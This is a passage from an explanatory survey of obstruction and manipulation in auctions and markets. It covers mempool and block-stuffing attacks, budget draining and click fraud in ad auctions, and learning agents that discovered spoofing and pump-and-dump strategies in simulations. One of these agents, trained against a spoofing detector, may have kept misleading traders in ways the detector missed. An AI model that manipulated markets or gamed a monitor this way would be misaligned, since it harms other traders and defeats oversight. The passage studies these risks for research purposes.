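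Developers have fixed some of these weaknesses. In 2021, *DETER*, by Li, Wang and Tang, described cheap ways to disable a mempool, and a patch to Ethereum's most widely used software blocked them in March 2023. The mempool attack by Yaish and colleagues gets around that patch by sending transactions in an unexpected order. Flashbots and the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development, acknowledged the new attacks and paid bounties, but Yaish and colleagues report no completed fix.

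Its proposed remedies have drawbacks. Limiting each account to one waiting transaction would make the mempool attack harder, but ordinary users could no longer have several transactions waiting at once. Producers could reject sanctioned transactions quickly if senders had to list every address involved, but accurate lists are difficult to write. Another proposal is to hide the schedule of proposers even from the proposers themselves, so that they can't prepare an attack for their own turn.

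A program can also find attacks of this kind. *Towards Automated Discovery of Asymmetric Mempool DoS in Blockchains* (2023) presents a tool that searches possible mempool states for ones that let an attacker do disproportionate damage. It found the known DETER attacks more than 100 times faster than earlier tools and discovered new weaknesses in major Ethereum software. Its designers defined what counted as damage but did not have to think of each attack.

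### Spam on fast, cheap chains

By 2025 much of the congestion on cheaper networks came from trading bots that were not necessarily trying to obstruct anyone. Many of these networks, such as Base, Optimism and Arbitrum, are "layer twos", which process transactions separately and record the results on Ethereum.

The bots look for price differences between trading pools. On Ethereum itself, a bot usually finds a profitable trade and then sends one transaction. On the cheap networks, many bots send transactions continually, and each transaction checks for a profit as it runs, though most find none. Category Labs' *Blockspace Under Pressure* cites the lack of a public mempool as a reason, since it makes it harder to look for specific opportunities in advance. The method resembles speculative triggering at Eurex.

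*Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* measured the gas used by trades that pass through several pools and end in the token they started with. (MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the profit available from adding or reordering transactions.) In the first quarter of 2025, these trades used 51% of the gas on Base and 55% on Optimism, but only 7% on Arbitrum. Category Labs estimates that spam used about a quarter of the gas on both Base and Arbitrum over all of 2025. The two studies cover different periods and measure slightly different things, so they don't show a trend.

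Other users pay for this. Flashbots' *MEV and The Limits of Scaling* found that spam bots on several layer twos used more than half of the gas but paid less than a tenth of the fees, so everyone else paid at least nine times as much per unit of gas. Base has compared its cheapest lane to an amusement park with a low ticket price and a long, stagnant queue.

A bot trying to block its rivals would be hard to spot. Wu and Öz point out in *To Wait or To Probe* that a failed transaction looks the same whether the bot lost a race for a real opportunity or was only guessing, so they had to study how the transactions ran to tell these two types of bot apart. A failed transaction alone would not reveal deliberate obstruction either.

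### Fees, longer auctions and private submission

Since August 2021, every Ethereum transaction has had to pay a base fee, which the network destroys. The base fee rises by 12.5% after each completely full block, so an attacker who keeps filling blocks pays more for each one. In the example below, blocks hold 100 million gas, a new one comes every 12 seconds and the base fee starts at 0.1 gwei. The figures exclude tips to block producers.

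| Length of the blockage | Cost at a constant fee | Cost with the rising base fee |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes (15 blocks) | 0.15 ETH | 0.39 ETH |
| 10 minutes (50 blocks) | 0.5 ETH | 29 ETH |
| 20 minutes (100 blocks) | 1 ETH | about 10,400 ETH |

The rule protects 20-minute auctions well but three-minute auctions poorly. Short auctions may be getting easier to stuff, because Ethereum's capacity is growing faster than its use. *Solving Spam, State Bloat, and Fee Volatility with a Single Parameter* (2026), a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, warns that base fees close to zero remove the cost of spam.

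The rising fee also does nothing to stop someone who buys a whole block and leaves it almost empty. The Special Mechanisms Group, a research team, demonstrated this by using the market between builders and proposers to push through a block that contained only its own transaction, according to Blockworks' *Ethereum transactions frozen for 12 seconds*. To shut rivals out of an auction this way, an attacker would have to outbid the other builders for every block until the auction closed.

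Longer auctions protect against both methods. After March 2020 MakerDAO extended its bidding window from ten minutes to six hours. At the 4 ETH per block that Fomo3D's winner paid, and with a block every 13.5 seconds, stuffing would have cost about 180 ETH for ten minutes and 6,400 ETH for six hours. Keepers also gained time to notice and repair a stuck bid. But a bidder may have to commit money for hours while the price of ETH moves, and may bid less as a result.

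The change's effect in practice is harder to judge. Kjaeer (2021), in *Quantitative analysis of makerDAOs liquidation system*, found that the system worked well most of the time and failed under stress, so a period without failures after the change would be weak evidence that it worked. But with a six-hour window, the keeper in auction 1866 would have had hours to get its bid through, whether or not the jam was deliberate.

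Private submission, in which a user sends a transaction directly to chosen block producers, can help against only some of these attacks. It could have helped MakerDAO's keepers, because their bids would not have depended on overcrowded public mempools. It would have done little for Fomo3D's players, who would still have had to outbid the winner for space in the block. Qin and colleagues found that private relays did not substantially reduce the traffic that competing bots put on the public network. Attackers can use private submission too. In the sanctions attack, an attacker who sent the transactions only to producers who can't include them would avoid even the small fees it might otherwise pay.

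## Draining a rival's budget in online advertising auctions

A bidder in an advertising auction can easily submit bids, unlike the keepers at MakerDAO, but it can run out of money. Search engines hold an auction every time somebody enters a search term. Advertisers choose the terms they want their ads to appear beside and state the most they will pay for a click.

*Vindictive Bidding in Keyword Auctions* (Zhou and Lukose, 2006) describes an auction format in which the highest bidder gets the top position, the second-highest gets the next one, and so on. For each click, an advertiser pays the bid of the advertiser directly below it. If the three highest bids are $3, $2 and $1, a click on the top ad costs $2 and a click on the second costs $1. The second advertiser could raise its bid to $2.99 and still pay $1, but the first would then pay $2.99.

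The second advertiser has a reason to do this because Google pauses a rival's ads once the rival reaches its spending limit, as Sparks (2017) explains in *WickFire, LLC v. TriMax Media, LLC, et al*. According to *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026), firms often plan their campaigns around a fixed budget, partly because it is hard to say what a click is worth.

### How draining works

In this invented example, a single ad slot attracts 1,000 clicks a day. Advertiser A values a click at $2 and has a daily budget of $500. Advertiser B values a click at $1.50 and has plenty of money. The reserve price, the least the platform will accept, is $0.10. A bids $2. This would be its best policy if it had no budget limit, because its bid affects only whether it wins, not what it pays.

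| | B bids $1.50 | B bids $1.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks A buys before its money runs out | 333 | 251 |
| A's profit | $167 | $2.51 |
| Clicks B then buys at $0.10 | 667 | 749 |
| B's profit | $933 | $1,048 |

A runs out of money even if B bids $1.50, which is what a click is worth to B. If B bids $1.99 instead, A runs out sooner, so B gets about 82 more clicks, makes $1.40 on each, and earns $115 more.

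B is now taking a risk by bidding 49 cents more than a click is worth to it. If A lowers its bid to $1.98, B wins at that price and loses 48 cents on every click, or $115 after 240 clicks. Retaliating costs A almost nothing, because B has left it with only $2.51 a day to lose. B would be wiser to bid $1.90. That would still bring in an extra $98, and A might not want to give up the $26 a day it would have left.

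B's gain also depends on who else is bidding. If a third advertiser bids $1.45, B has to pay that much per click after A's budget runs out, so the extra 82 clicks earn it only $4.

### Vindictive and spiteful bidding

Zhou and Lukose call a bid vindictive if it makes a competitor pay more without changing what the bidder itself pays. The motive can be purely financial. In their account, two large advertisers have limited budgets, and the one whose budget lasts longer gets the top position at the third bidder's price.

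They also work out an example in which both advertisers bid this way. One values a click at $1 and the other at $0.50, and each starts by bidding that amount. The top position gets twice as many clicks as the second, and the next bid below theirs is $0.10. The lower bidder raises its bid to $0.99. The other then drops to $0.98, which leaves its rival on top, paying 98 cents for clicks worth 50. They keep undercutting each other by a cent until the bids reach $0.56 and $0.55. The $1 advertiser is then on top and would do no better in second place. It pays only five cents a click more than at the start, so the threat of retaliation protects it fairly well. With three vindictive bidders, there may be no stable set of bids.

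The evidence that advertisers did this is thinner. Zhou and Lukose examined the top seven bids on each of 55 search terms related to "inkjet". About 40% of neighbouring bids were equal or one cent apart. But equal bids don't meet their definition of a vindictive pair, and a one-cent gap also appears when the upper bidder has just outbid the lower one. Software could produce such gaps too. In 2002, when advertisers still paid what they bid, some programs cut a bid to one cent above the next, according to *Strategic Bidder Behavior in Sponsored Search Auctions*. GoToast's bidding software is better evidence of demand for the tactic, because it offered a rule called "Gap Jammer" that Zhou and Lukose identify with vindictive bidding.

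Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham, in *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, study bidders who care about their rivals' losses as well as their own profit. Such a bidder maximises

(1 − α) · own profit − α · rivals' profit

where α, between 0 and 1, measures the spite. They point out that this can be rational in a closed market, where a competitor's loss today is likely to become one's own gain later. In the example with A and B, "later" is the same afternoon.

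Auctions in which the winner pays the next-highest bid are especially vulnerable to budget draining, because the loser sets the price. According to *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions* (2003), a spiteful bidder in these auctions should bid more than the item is worth to it. Brandt and colleagues find that with even slight spite, these auctions earn the seller more than first-price auctions, in which winners pay their own bids.

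Both results hold without budget limits. *Keyword Search Advertising and Limited Budgets* adds these limits and finds that advertisers may raise their bids as high as they can, either to get rid of a budget-limited competitor sooner or to reduce their own costs. Even an advertiser with a tight budget may bid more than a click is worth to it.

### Using up a rival's money in larger auctions

The tactic is older than search advertising. *Multiple-Object Auctions with Budget Constrained Bidders* (Benoît and Krishna, 1999) describes two items sold one after the other to three bidders with budgets of 100, 80 and 20. Every bidder values the first item at 50 and the second at 40. The richest bidder raises the price of the first item to just under 50 and lets the second-richest win it. The winner then has about 30 left, so the richest bidder buys the second item for just over 30 and gains almost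 10. It would have gained nothing by winning the first item for 50.

Dropping out early doesn't help the second-richest bidder. If the richest won the first item, both would still have enough money to bid 40 for the second, and neither would profit from it.

This works only if there is something left to buy after the rival has spent its money. The model also makes the strong assumption that everyone knows everyone else's budget, though real bidders do try to find out. Benoît and Krishna cite an account of the American radio spectrum auctions in which the telephone company GTE made assessing rivals' budgets a main part of its preparation. The same account describes the advantage of bidding on less important licences to use up rivals' money.

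A bidder may want to raise a rival's price even when that won't affect who wins the auction. *Gaming in Combinatorial Clock Auctions* (Janssen and Karamychev, 2013) gives two reasons why phone companies might. A rival that pays more for its licences may have to pay more to finance its network, and shareholders may judge managers by comparing what each company paid. In the auctions the paper studies, companies bid on packages of frequencies, and each winner's price depends on what the others offered for larger packages, so a company can make its rivals pay more by placing bids that are unlikely to win. Janssen and Karamychev assume that companies do this only when it costs them nothing, and find that companies still bid more than some packages are worth to them.

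Austria's 2013 spectrum auction raised about €2 billion. The regulator reported that the three bidders had made more than 4,000 bids in the final round, over 65% of them for the largest packages allowed. Without the bids for very large packages, the auction would have raised about €1 billion, though all three companies might have bid differently if such bids hadn't counted. We can't infer from this difference why the companies made these bids, since a company might really want half the spectrum.

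### Fake clicks

Competitor click fraud is a cruder way to drain a rival's budget. It adds clicks from programs or from people who don't intend to buy, whereas vindictive bidding raises the price the rival pays for each click.

In the example with A and B, suppose B bids its true value of $1.50 and all of A's 333 clicks are fake. A spends its whole budget without reaching any customers. B can buy all 1,000 genuine clicks at $0.10 and earn $1,400, which is $467 more than it would earn honestly. B also avoids winning at too high a price. Its main remaining risk is that Google or a court will find out.

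In 2014 someone was selling a service that drained rivals' ad budgets, apparently without much worry about getting caught. Krebs on Security's *Service Drains Competitors' Online Ad Budget* (2014) reports that the seller used Google's trademark in his nickname, advertised in videos on Google's YouTube and gave Gmail addresses as contacts.

### WickFire and TriMax

WickFire and TriMax Media, two American companies that place search ads for merchants, accused each other of click fraud, and TriMax also accused WickFire of using its bids to drain TriMax's budget. Each pays Google for every click and earns a commission if the customer buys something. WickFire sued, alleging that TriMax had repeatedly clicked on WickFire's ads and placed ads that posed as WickFire's.

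At the trial in 2017, the jury heard evidence that TriMax's side had clicked 4,080 times, working 12 to 14 hours a day over several months. At an illustrative $5 per click, those clicks would have cost $20,400. WickFire claimed a loss of $334,000 because, it said, dealing with the clicks had delayed a new coupon website by six months.

TriMax's counterclaim resembles the example with A and B. TriMax alleged that WickFire placed ads just below TriMax's and bid very high until TriMax's budget ran out, then easily won the auctions with other ads. WickFire replied that TriMax chose its own bids, never paid more than it bid and could have used the same strategy.

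The jury awarded WickFire $2,318,000. It also found that WickFire had interfered with TriMax's contracts but had a "colorable right" (a plausible legal claim) to do so. Sparks, the trial judge, upheld the verdict.

The appeals court threw out the whole award in February 2021. *WickFire, L.L.C. v. Woodruff* (Owen, 2021) rejects the larger part, $1,984,000 for interference with existing contracts, because WickFire had not shown that TriMax caused anyone to break a contract. It rejects the other $334,000 because WickFire's expert never explained how he had calculated it. The trial court later ordered that WickFire take nothing, according to Sherbrooke Record's *District court closes the door permanently on Wickfire's meritless claims*, a press release that favours TriMax.

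None of this makes click fraud legal. Owen warns against reading the decision as endorsing TriMax's conduct, and Sparks had cited earlier rulings that treat click fraud as unlawful. The appeals court, however, saw nothing to indicate that the bidding was illegal, though it added that the jury might have been thinking of another accusation, that WickFire had paid kickbacks.

An advertiser that bids aggressively to drain a rival's budget probably faces little legal risk in the United States. Using fake clicks is legally risky, but the victim may struggle to prove how much money it lost. *Catching Up On Some Recent Click Fraud Rulings*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes a similar case from 2017, in which one seller of satellite phones accused another of using fake clicks.

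### Draining a budget without clicks

Some advertisers pay each time their ad appears, whether or not anyone clicks. In *AdBudgetKiller*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2018) tested whether a competitor could drain a chosen advertiser's budget this way. They focused on retargeting, which shows a shop's ads to people who have already visited its website. Their system worked out which visitors a shop wanted to reach, then made automated visitors look like those people and repeatedly loaded the shop's ads.

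The system identified the targeting strategies of 254 (87%) of 291 advertisers chosen from a list of the 500 most popular websites. The researchers then attacked their own advertiser account and three real advertisers, within what they considered ethical and legal limits. They loaded 40,958 ads and drained up to $155.89 within an hour.

That comes to about $3.81 per thousand ads. At this pace, A's $500 budget would last a little over three hours. A large retailer would hardly notice the loss, but a small shop might be out of the auction before noon. The study shows that the method worked in 2018, but not that any competitor had used it. Ad networks check for fake traffic in real time, but Kim and colleagues note that the huge volume makes it hard to catch.

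### Steering a bidder that learns

Many advertisers leave the bidding to a program that learns from past auctions. A common goal is to minimise regret, the difference between what the program earned and what it would have earned by always using the best single bid. One standard method, multiplicative weights, gives each possible bid a weight and increases the weights of bids that would have done well. The program then picks bids at random, favouring those with larger weights.

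Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, set two regret-minimizing bidding programs against each other in repeated auctions where the winner pays the other's bid. One program's owner valued the item at 1 and the other's at 0.5. The first program soon won every time, but paid only about 0.27 on average, instead of the 0.5 it would have paid if the second had bid its full value. Once the second program always loses, all its bids earn nothing, so it has no reason to prefer bidding 0.5 to bidding 0.1.

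An advertiser can exploit this by reporting a false value to its own program. Suppose the item is worth 0.4 to the advertiser and 0.5 to a rival that also bids through a program. If the advertiser reports 0.4, it always loses. If it reports 1, it always wins, pays about 0.27, and gains 0.13 each time. The rival's program could punish the false report by bidding 0.5, as A could punish B in the earlier example, but it doesn't because it would earn nothing by doing so.

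Kolumbus and Nisan find that lying brings no lasting gain in first-price auctions with a large class of learning programs, provided the programs' bids settle into a stable pattern. They also expect lying to have a smaller effect in real ad auctions, where many advertisers compete.

A rival in a first-price auction can also make a program keep overpaying after the rival lowers its own bids. In a second invented example, a program values a click at $1 and can bid either 30 or 70 cents. It always uses the bid that would have earned more in total so far. For 500 auctions, a rival bids 60 cents, so the program learns to bid 70. The rival then drops to 20 cents. A bid of 30 cents would now win, but the 70-cent bid has a $150 lead in past earnings, so the program takes another 375 auctions to switch. It overpays by 40 cents in each, or $150 in total, and during those auctions the rival no longer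 has to risk winning at 60 cents.

After 1,000 auctions, this program has earned $350, the same as it would have earned by bidding 30 cents every time. Its regret is zero, even though the rival has steered it for much of the day. *Mean-based algorithms* (2026) similarly argues that programs that rely on average past results are predictable but don't necessarily suffer high regret when somebody exploits this.

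It is less clear how far a rival can push this. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) shows that in some games, a player who knows how such a program works can earn more in every round than it could by committing to one strategy against a rational opponent. But *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) proves that no efficient method finds the best such strategy in every game. This result offers only modest protection, because an attacker can profit without finding the best strategy.

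False information makes learning harder as well. Foscari, Tullii and Perchet (2026), in *Do Not Trust The Auctioneer*, study first-price auctions in which a losing bidder may see a fake competing bid instead of the real one. The fake bid doesn't change who wins, but it misleads the bidder's program about the competition, much as spoofing does. Their solution includes a method that ignores the suspect reports, so fake bids can't mislead it, but it learns more slowly. Its regret over T auctions grows roughly as T^(2/3), compared with √T when the reports are useful. For a million auctions, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 compared with 1,000.

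### Making the money last

The simplest defence against draining is to spread the budget over the day. One way is throttling, which *Dynamic Budget Throttling in Repeated Second-Price Auctions* (2022) models as a choice in each auction between bidding one's full value and sitting out. Throttling wouldn't help A much, because although A would appear all day, B would still pay only $0.10 whenever A sat out. B would therefore gain just as much from bidding $1.99.

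Pacing works better because A stays in every auction and lowers its bids instead. Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026), in *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions*, analyse a simple version. The program bids its value times a multiplier λ, and after each auction it updates the multiplier:

new λ = λ + η · (ρ − p)

Here ρ is the average budget per auction, p is what the program has just paid and η sets the step size. A's average budget is $0.50. If η = 0.01 and B bids $1.50, A's bid falls by two cents after each win and rises by one cent after each loss. A's bid therefore hovers around $1.50, and A wins about a third of the auctions. A never runs out of money if its first bid is $0.50 or less.

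B wins the rest but now has to pay A's bid. The table gives approximate results for a full day if B keeps to one bid.

| B's bid | A's clicks | A's profit | B's clicks | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.87 | 575 | $650 | 425 | $268 |
| $1.50 | 333 | $167 | 667 | $0 |
| $1.99 | 251 | $3 | 749 | −$367 |

B now loses money if it drains A. Its best steady bid is about $0.87, well below what a click is worth to it. The platform also has a reason to offer pacing, because it collects about $870 at that bid, compared with $575 when B drains A. Pacing is the usual method on very large ad platforms, according to Fikioris and colleagues.

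Fikioris and colleagues prove that even though the program's next bid is easy to predict, a rival that constantly changes its own bids to exploit this gains little beyond a simpler benchmark. In that benchmark, the rival can split the day into two phases, spending heavily in one and lightly in the other, while the program adapts to each. Over T auctions, no strategy beats the benchmark by more than a term that grows as T^(2/3), which is a shrinking share of the total as T increases.

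The proof assumes that both sides maximize value within their budgets, that every auction's values are drawn from the same distribution, and that the program's values don't get arbitrarily close to zero. If the last condition fails, a rival can gain considerably more by keeping the program in transition. For first-price auctions, the result holds only if the program has to use a multiplier.

Pacing helps little against fake clicks. The formula includes the money spent on them, so A's program would lower its bids and stay in the auction all day but win fewer real customers.

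## Learning agents that found market manipulation in simulations

An advertiser can steer a rival's bidding program because the program learns from past auctions. Learning agents can also manipulate others, and in several simulated markets they have learned to make money by misleading other traders or pushing the price around. How much we can learn from these experiments depends mostly on how much the agent had to work out for itself. Spoofing is an unsurprising result if the agent's designers included "spoof" among its possible moves.

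### Manipulation supplied by the designers

Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained a "manipulator" on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. The agent could buy, hold or sell, and earned a bonus each time it changed its position, so the reward directly encouraged frequent trading. Its trades had no effect on the simulated prices, so it couldn't have misled anyone. The experiment describes the returns of a frequent trader but can't show that an agent would discover manipulation.

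Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, gave their agent spoofing as a ready-made action. The agent trades two futures contracts in a rising market, and its goal is to own as many as possible. Its possible holdings form a small grid, with one cell blocked because nobody will trade. The agent has four honest moves (buying or selling either contract), a spoofing version of each, and the option to do nothing. A spoofing move can shift the blocked cell, and this shift represents other traders responding to false orders.

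From one position, spoofing reaches the target in two moves and honest trading takes four. Each move carries a penalty of 1, so spoofing is the better policy. The program calculated this from the complete rules of the game, without trial and error. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues note that manipulation might not be optimal on a different grid, and that they chose theirs partly for this reason.

In the experiment, when every spoofing move carried a penalty of 4.53, only honest moves remained optimal. Making spoofing unreliable was a weaker deterrent, because the agent still spoofed from some positions even when the false orders had only a 10% chance of shifting the blocked cell.

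Every spoofing move in this model is fined, though, which adds 3.53 to the normal cost of a move. If a regulator caught only one in a hundred, the fine would have to be 353 to have the same average effect.

### An agent that learned to spoof

Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, asked whether an agent that only tries to make money would find spoofing without help. His simulated stock market has three groups of traders:

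- 500 noise traders, who bid and offer at random around a private estimate of the stock's value;
- 500 value traders, who buy when the price is below their own estimate and sell when it is above;
- 10 order-book readers, fast traders who forecast short-term price moves from the orders waiting to buy and sell.

The learning agent has six actions. It can buy a set number of shares immediately, place a bid for shares slightly below the current price, sell everything it owns, cancel its unfilled orders, replace them with new ones, or do nothing. Each of these actions is legal and ordinary. To spoof, the agent has to buy shares, place large bids below the market, sell once the order-book readers have pushed up the price, and cancel the bids.

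The agent uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run reward for each action in each situation. After each action, the agent updates the estimate based on what happened. A situation is defined by the answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent owns shares and whether it has unfilled orders, so there are at most 128 situations and 768 estimates to learn. The reward is the profit or loss on each sale, minus a small charge for every request the agent sends to the exchange.

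Byrd first gave the agent only three of its six possible actions (buying immediately, selling and doing nothing), and it learned to make about $405 a day honestly. When it had all six, it learned to spoof after ten simulated days of training. Its average daily profit rose from $23,644 with bids of 750 shares to $120,997 at 1,500, then fell to $61,764 at 2,500. A spoofing program that Byrd wrote by hand made $88,985, less than the learning agent made at four of the six bid sizes he tried.

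The table shows average daily profits. The fourth row is the agent with bids of 2,500 shares, and the last two rows are agents that Byrd tried to train not to spoof. A detector scored each agent's behaviour from 0 (honest) to 1 (spoofing).

| Agent | Detector score | Agent's profit | Fastest order-book reader | Each other order-book reader | Each value trader | Each noise trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
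| Fixed honest rules | 0.000 | $517 | $1,985 | −$1,654 | −$30 | $55 |
| Fixed spoofing rules | 0.842 | $48,627 | −$14,827 | −$158,853 | $531 | $2,261 |
| Learner with three actions | 0.000 | $405 | $2,123 | −$1,776 | −$32 | $59 |
| Learner with six actions | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$214,718 | −$756,587 | $3,413 | $10,510 |
| Learner with reranked actions | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$12,070 | −$83,964 | $227 | $1,263 |
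| Learner with reshaped rewards | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$10,882 | −$86,130 | $263 | $1,268 |

The spoofing hurt the order-book readers, but very little of the money they lost went to the spoofer. In the fourth row, the ten readers together lost about $7.0 million a day, and the agent earned less than 1% of that. Nearly all the rest went to the value and noise traders, probably because the misled readers bought from them at inflated prices and sold to them too cheaply. Byrd suggests that these traders gained because the readers could no longer exploit them, but that can't be the main reason, since the readers as a group were already losing money when the agent followed honest rules.

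The harm also kept growing after it stopped benefiting the agent. As bids rose from 1,500 to 2,500 shares, the agent's profit halved, while a typical reader's loss rose from $546,697 to $756,587. The agent's profit is therefore a poor guide to the harm it does.

The agent's messages took 33 nanoseconds to reach the exchange, while the fastest reader's took 21 microseconds, over 600 times as long. This speed usually let the agent withdraw a false bid before anyone traded against it. It still suffered rare but catastrophic losses, which Byrd thinks probably happened when somebody accepted the false bids.

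The agent started with all the actions it needed to spoof, including the ability to bid for more shares while waiting to sell, and Byrd had already checked that a fixed set of rules could spoof profitably using them. The agent discovered how to combine them. This is still an important result, because a firm with no thought of spoofing could easily give its agent the same six actions.

Alvaro Cartea, Patrick Chang and Gabriel Garcia-Arenas wrote a 2023 paper on spoofing and manipulating order books with learning algorithms. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, cite it for the risk that an algorithm will manipulate prices unintentionally, because doing so raises its profit.

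### Training with a spoofing detector

Byrd then tried to keep the six actions and remove the spoofing. No single action is wrong, so a programmer can't simply forbid spoofing. Byrd instead trained a neural network to recognise it from a trader's last 20 orders and cancellations. The training data came from simulations with his hand-written spoofing program, which produced about 3% of the 2.6 million sequences. The network's only inputs were whether each message was an order or a cancellation and whether it concerned buying or selling. On about 520,000 sequences not used in training, it missed one case of spoofing and raised 36 false alarms.

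He used the detector in two ways. The first, reward shaping, reduces the reward for a profitable sale according to the detector's score D:

new reward = profit · (1 − D)

If the agent makes $1,000 on a sale and the detector scores its recent behaviour at 0.9, the agent learns as if it had made $100.

The second method, action reranking, checks each possible action before the agent chooses. The agent normally picks an action with a probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is its estimate in the table. Reranking changes this to

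probability of an action ∝ e^(Q · (1 − D))

where D is now the score the agent would get if it took that action next. Suppose placing a large bid has an estimate of 2 and doing nothing has an estimate of 1. Without the detector, the agent bids 73% of the time. If bidding would score 0.9 and doing nothing would score zero, it bids 31% of the time.

This formula discourages spoofing without ruling it out, because even an action with a score of 1 still has some chance of being chosen. If the agent expects an action to lose money, so that Q is negative, a high score makes the action more likely.

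Both methods brought the detector's average score below 0.08. The agents made about $20,000 to $22,000 a day, around a third of what the unguided agent earned with 2,500-share bids and under a fifth of its best result. Byrd concludes that the agents earned good profits without learning to spoof.

The other traders' losses make this hard to fully accept. A typical order-book reader lost about $84,000 to $86,000 a day in these markets, over 50 times as much as when the agent followed honest rules and more than half as much as when it followed the fixed spoofing rules. An honest strategy seems unlikely to cause such losses. The agents may have kept spoofing occasionally, or they may have misled the order-book readers in a way the detector missed. The detector had learned from one hand-written program and ignored prices and quantities, so it could have missed other kinds of manipulation.

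Byrd acknowledges that this kind of guidance can only prevent behaviour that the detector recognises, and he recommends combining several detectors. It would also help to keep one detector out of training and use it only for checking, because an agent trained against a detector learns to lower that detector's score and may still harm its rivals.

### Moving the price by trading

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo studied an agent that cannot place false orders. It chooses only how much to buy or sell at each of 21 steps, and it must end with no position. It can make money only through the effect of its own trades on the price.

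In their model, the market price S changes at each step according to

S_t = S_(t−1) + f(v_t) + σ · ξ_t

where v_t is the amount the agent buys (negative if it sells), σ is the volatility and ξ_t is random noise. The function f is the lasting effect of the trade:

f(v) = θ · sign(v) · |v|^δ

The agent trades at S_(t−1) + κ · v_t rather than exactly at the market price, so large purchases cost more per unit and large sales bring in less per unit. In the experiments, θ is 0.0001, κ is 0.0003 and δ is 0.1.

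Because δ is less than 1, the impact is concave, so doubling a trade less than doubles its effect. With δ at 0.1, the effect increases by only 7%. Many small purchases therefore raise the price far more than one large purchase of the same total. If the agent buys 1.4 units at once, the price rises by about 0.00010. Buying them in 20 pieces of 0.07 raises it by about 0.00153, or 15 times as much.

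The agent can then sell all 1.4 units in the last step. The table leaves out the noise and compares the result with that of a linear model (δ = 1). All prices are relative to the starting price.

| | Concave impact (δ = 0.1) | Linear impact (δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Market price after 20 purchases | +0.00153 | +0.00014 |
| Average price the agent pays | +0.00075 | +0.00009 |
| Price at which it sells | +0.00111 | −0.00028 |
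| Profit on 1.4 units | +0.0005 | −0.0005 |

This is a pump-and-dump, in which a trader pushes up the price and then sells. The only penalty for the large sale is the cost term κ, which lowers the agent's selling price by 0.00042. The earlier price rise more than makes up for this when price impact is concave, but not when it is linear.

Tsaknaki and colleagues compared two ways for a trader to find such a strategy without knowing θ, κ and δ. The first starts from the form of the equations, estimates the three numbers from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders, and calculates the best strategy from the estimates. The second uses reinforcement learning without the equations. Its inputs are the price, the time and the trader's own holdings, and it trains on 500 round trips. The researchers tested the strategies in 1,000 new simulations for each level of volatility.

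| Volatility per step | Learning agent | Model fitted to 500 orders | Model fitted to 5,000 orders | Optimiser that knows the true numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.002) | 5 | −1,071 | 13 | 23 |
| Intermediate (0.003) | 5 | −2,562 | 1 | 25 |
| High (0.0168) | 11 | −5,942 | −4,082 | 48 |

The figures are average profits in ten-thousandths, as in the worked example, so 5 means 0.0005. At intermediate volatility, the learner beats both fitted models. At low volatility, it loses to the model with 5,000 orders but still beats the one with 500. At high volatility, its profit is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the fitted models lose heavily on average.

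The fitted models do badly because δ is hard to estimate in a noisy market. At intermediate volatility, the estimate from 500 orders was 0.79, when the true value was 0.1. An optimiser that relies on a wrong estimate can trade far too much, whereas the learner only has to find some profitable trades. When data were scarce, practice was therefore more useful than knowing the right theory. This result suggests that a firm's agent could manipulate a market even if nobody understands that market well enough to model it.

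The agent's reward at each step was S · v − κ · v², which is positive for any purchase that isn't too large. The agent learned to buy for 20 steps, and the rules then forced it to sell. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign of the first term, the agent learned to sell first and buy back at the end. Both patterns make the same average profit in this market, so the reward and the closing rule largely determined the agent's strategy. It still had to learn to keep its trades small, since it could buy up to 15 units at a time and buying that many would have lost money.

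It is unclear which volatility is closest to reality. The high level, 0.0168, comes from Microsoft's shares in April 2018, but it is the volatility over a whole order lasting 0.39 trading days, and the simulation applies it to each of the 21 steps. Spread over the steps, it would be 0.0168 / √21, or about 0.0037, which is close to the level at which the learner did best, so its failure at the high level may not be the realistic result. On the other hand, the very low δ favours the manipulator, who would hold a smaller position if impact were closer to linear.

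### Drawing trend followers into a bubble

In the price-impact model, the price follows an equation and nobody reacts to the agent. Other experiments include traders who buy because the price has risen. Tsaknaki and colleagues describe one from 2020 by Takanobu Mizuta, who used a genetic algorithm, a program that keeps many candidate strategies, copies the most successful ones and varies them at random. The algorithm arrived at a pump-and-dump in an artificial market with trend-following traders. Unlike the agent of Martínez-Miranda and colleagues, it had no spoofing or pumping action to choose, so it had more to discover.

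Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji went further by putting several learning agents into the same market. Goldstein's *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (2026) dates their working paper to 2025, and Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) brought the research to a wider audience in October. The agents are speculators with inside knowledge of how an asset's value is changing. They trade alongside positive-feedback investors, who buy after a rise and sell after a fall, and arbitrageurs, who bet against mispricing but have limited capital.

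When the asset's value rises, the speculators, who never communicate with each other, buy more than the news justifies. The positive-feedback investors follow, the price overshoots, and the speculators sell to them as it falls back. The speculators do the reverse after bad news.

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) gives two reasons why it should be difficult for agents to inflate a bubble together. First, they have to resist selling early. In an invented example, two speculators have pushed a $100 share to $110 and will get $107 each if both sell tomorrow. If one sells today, it gets $109 and the other gets $103. Each would therefore like to sell first, so a plan that suited both at the start collapses once the bubble is large. Second, if one speculator never joins in and no large bubble forms, the others have little means of punishing it.

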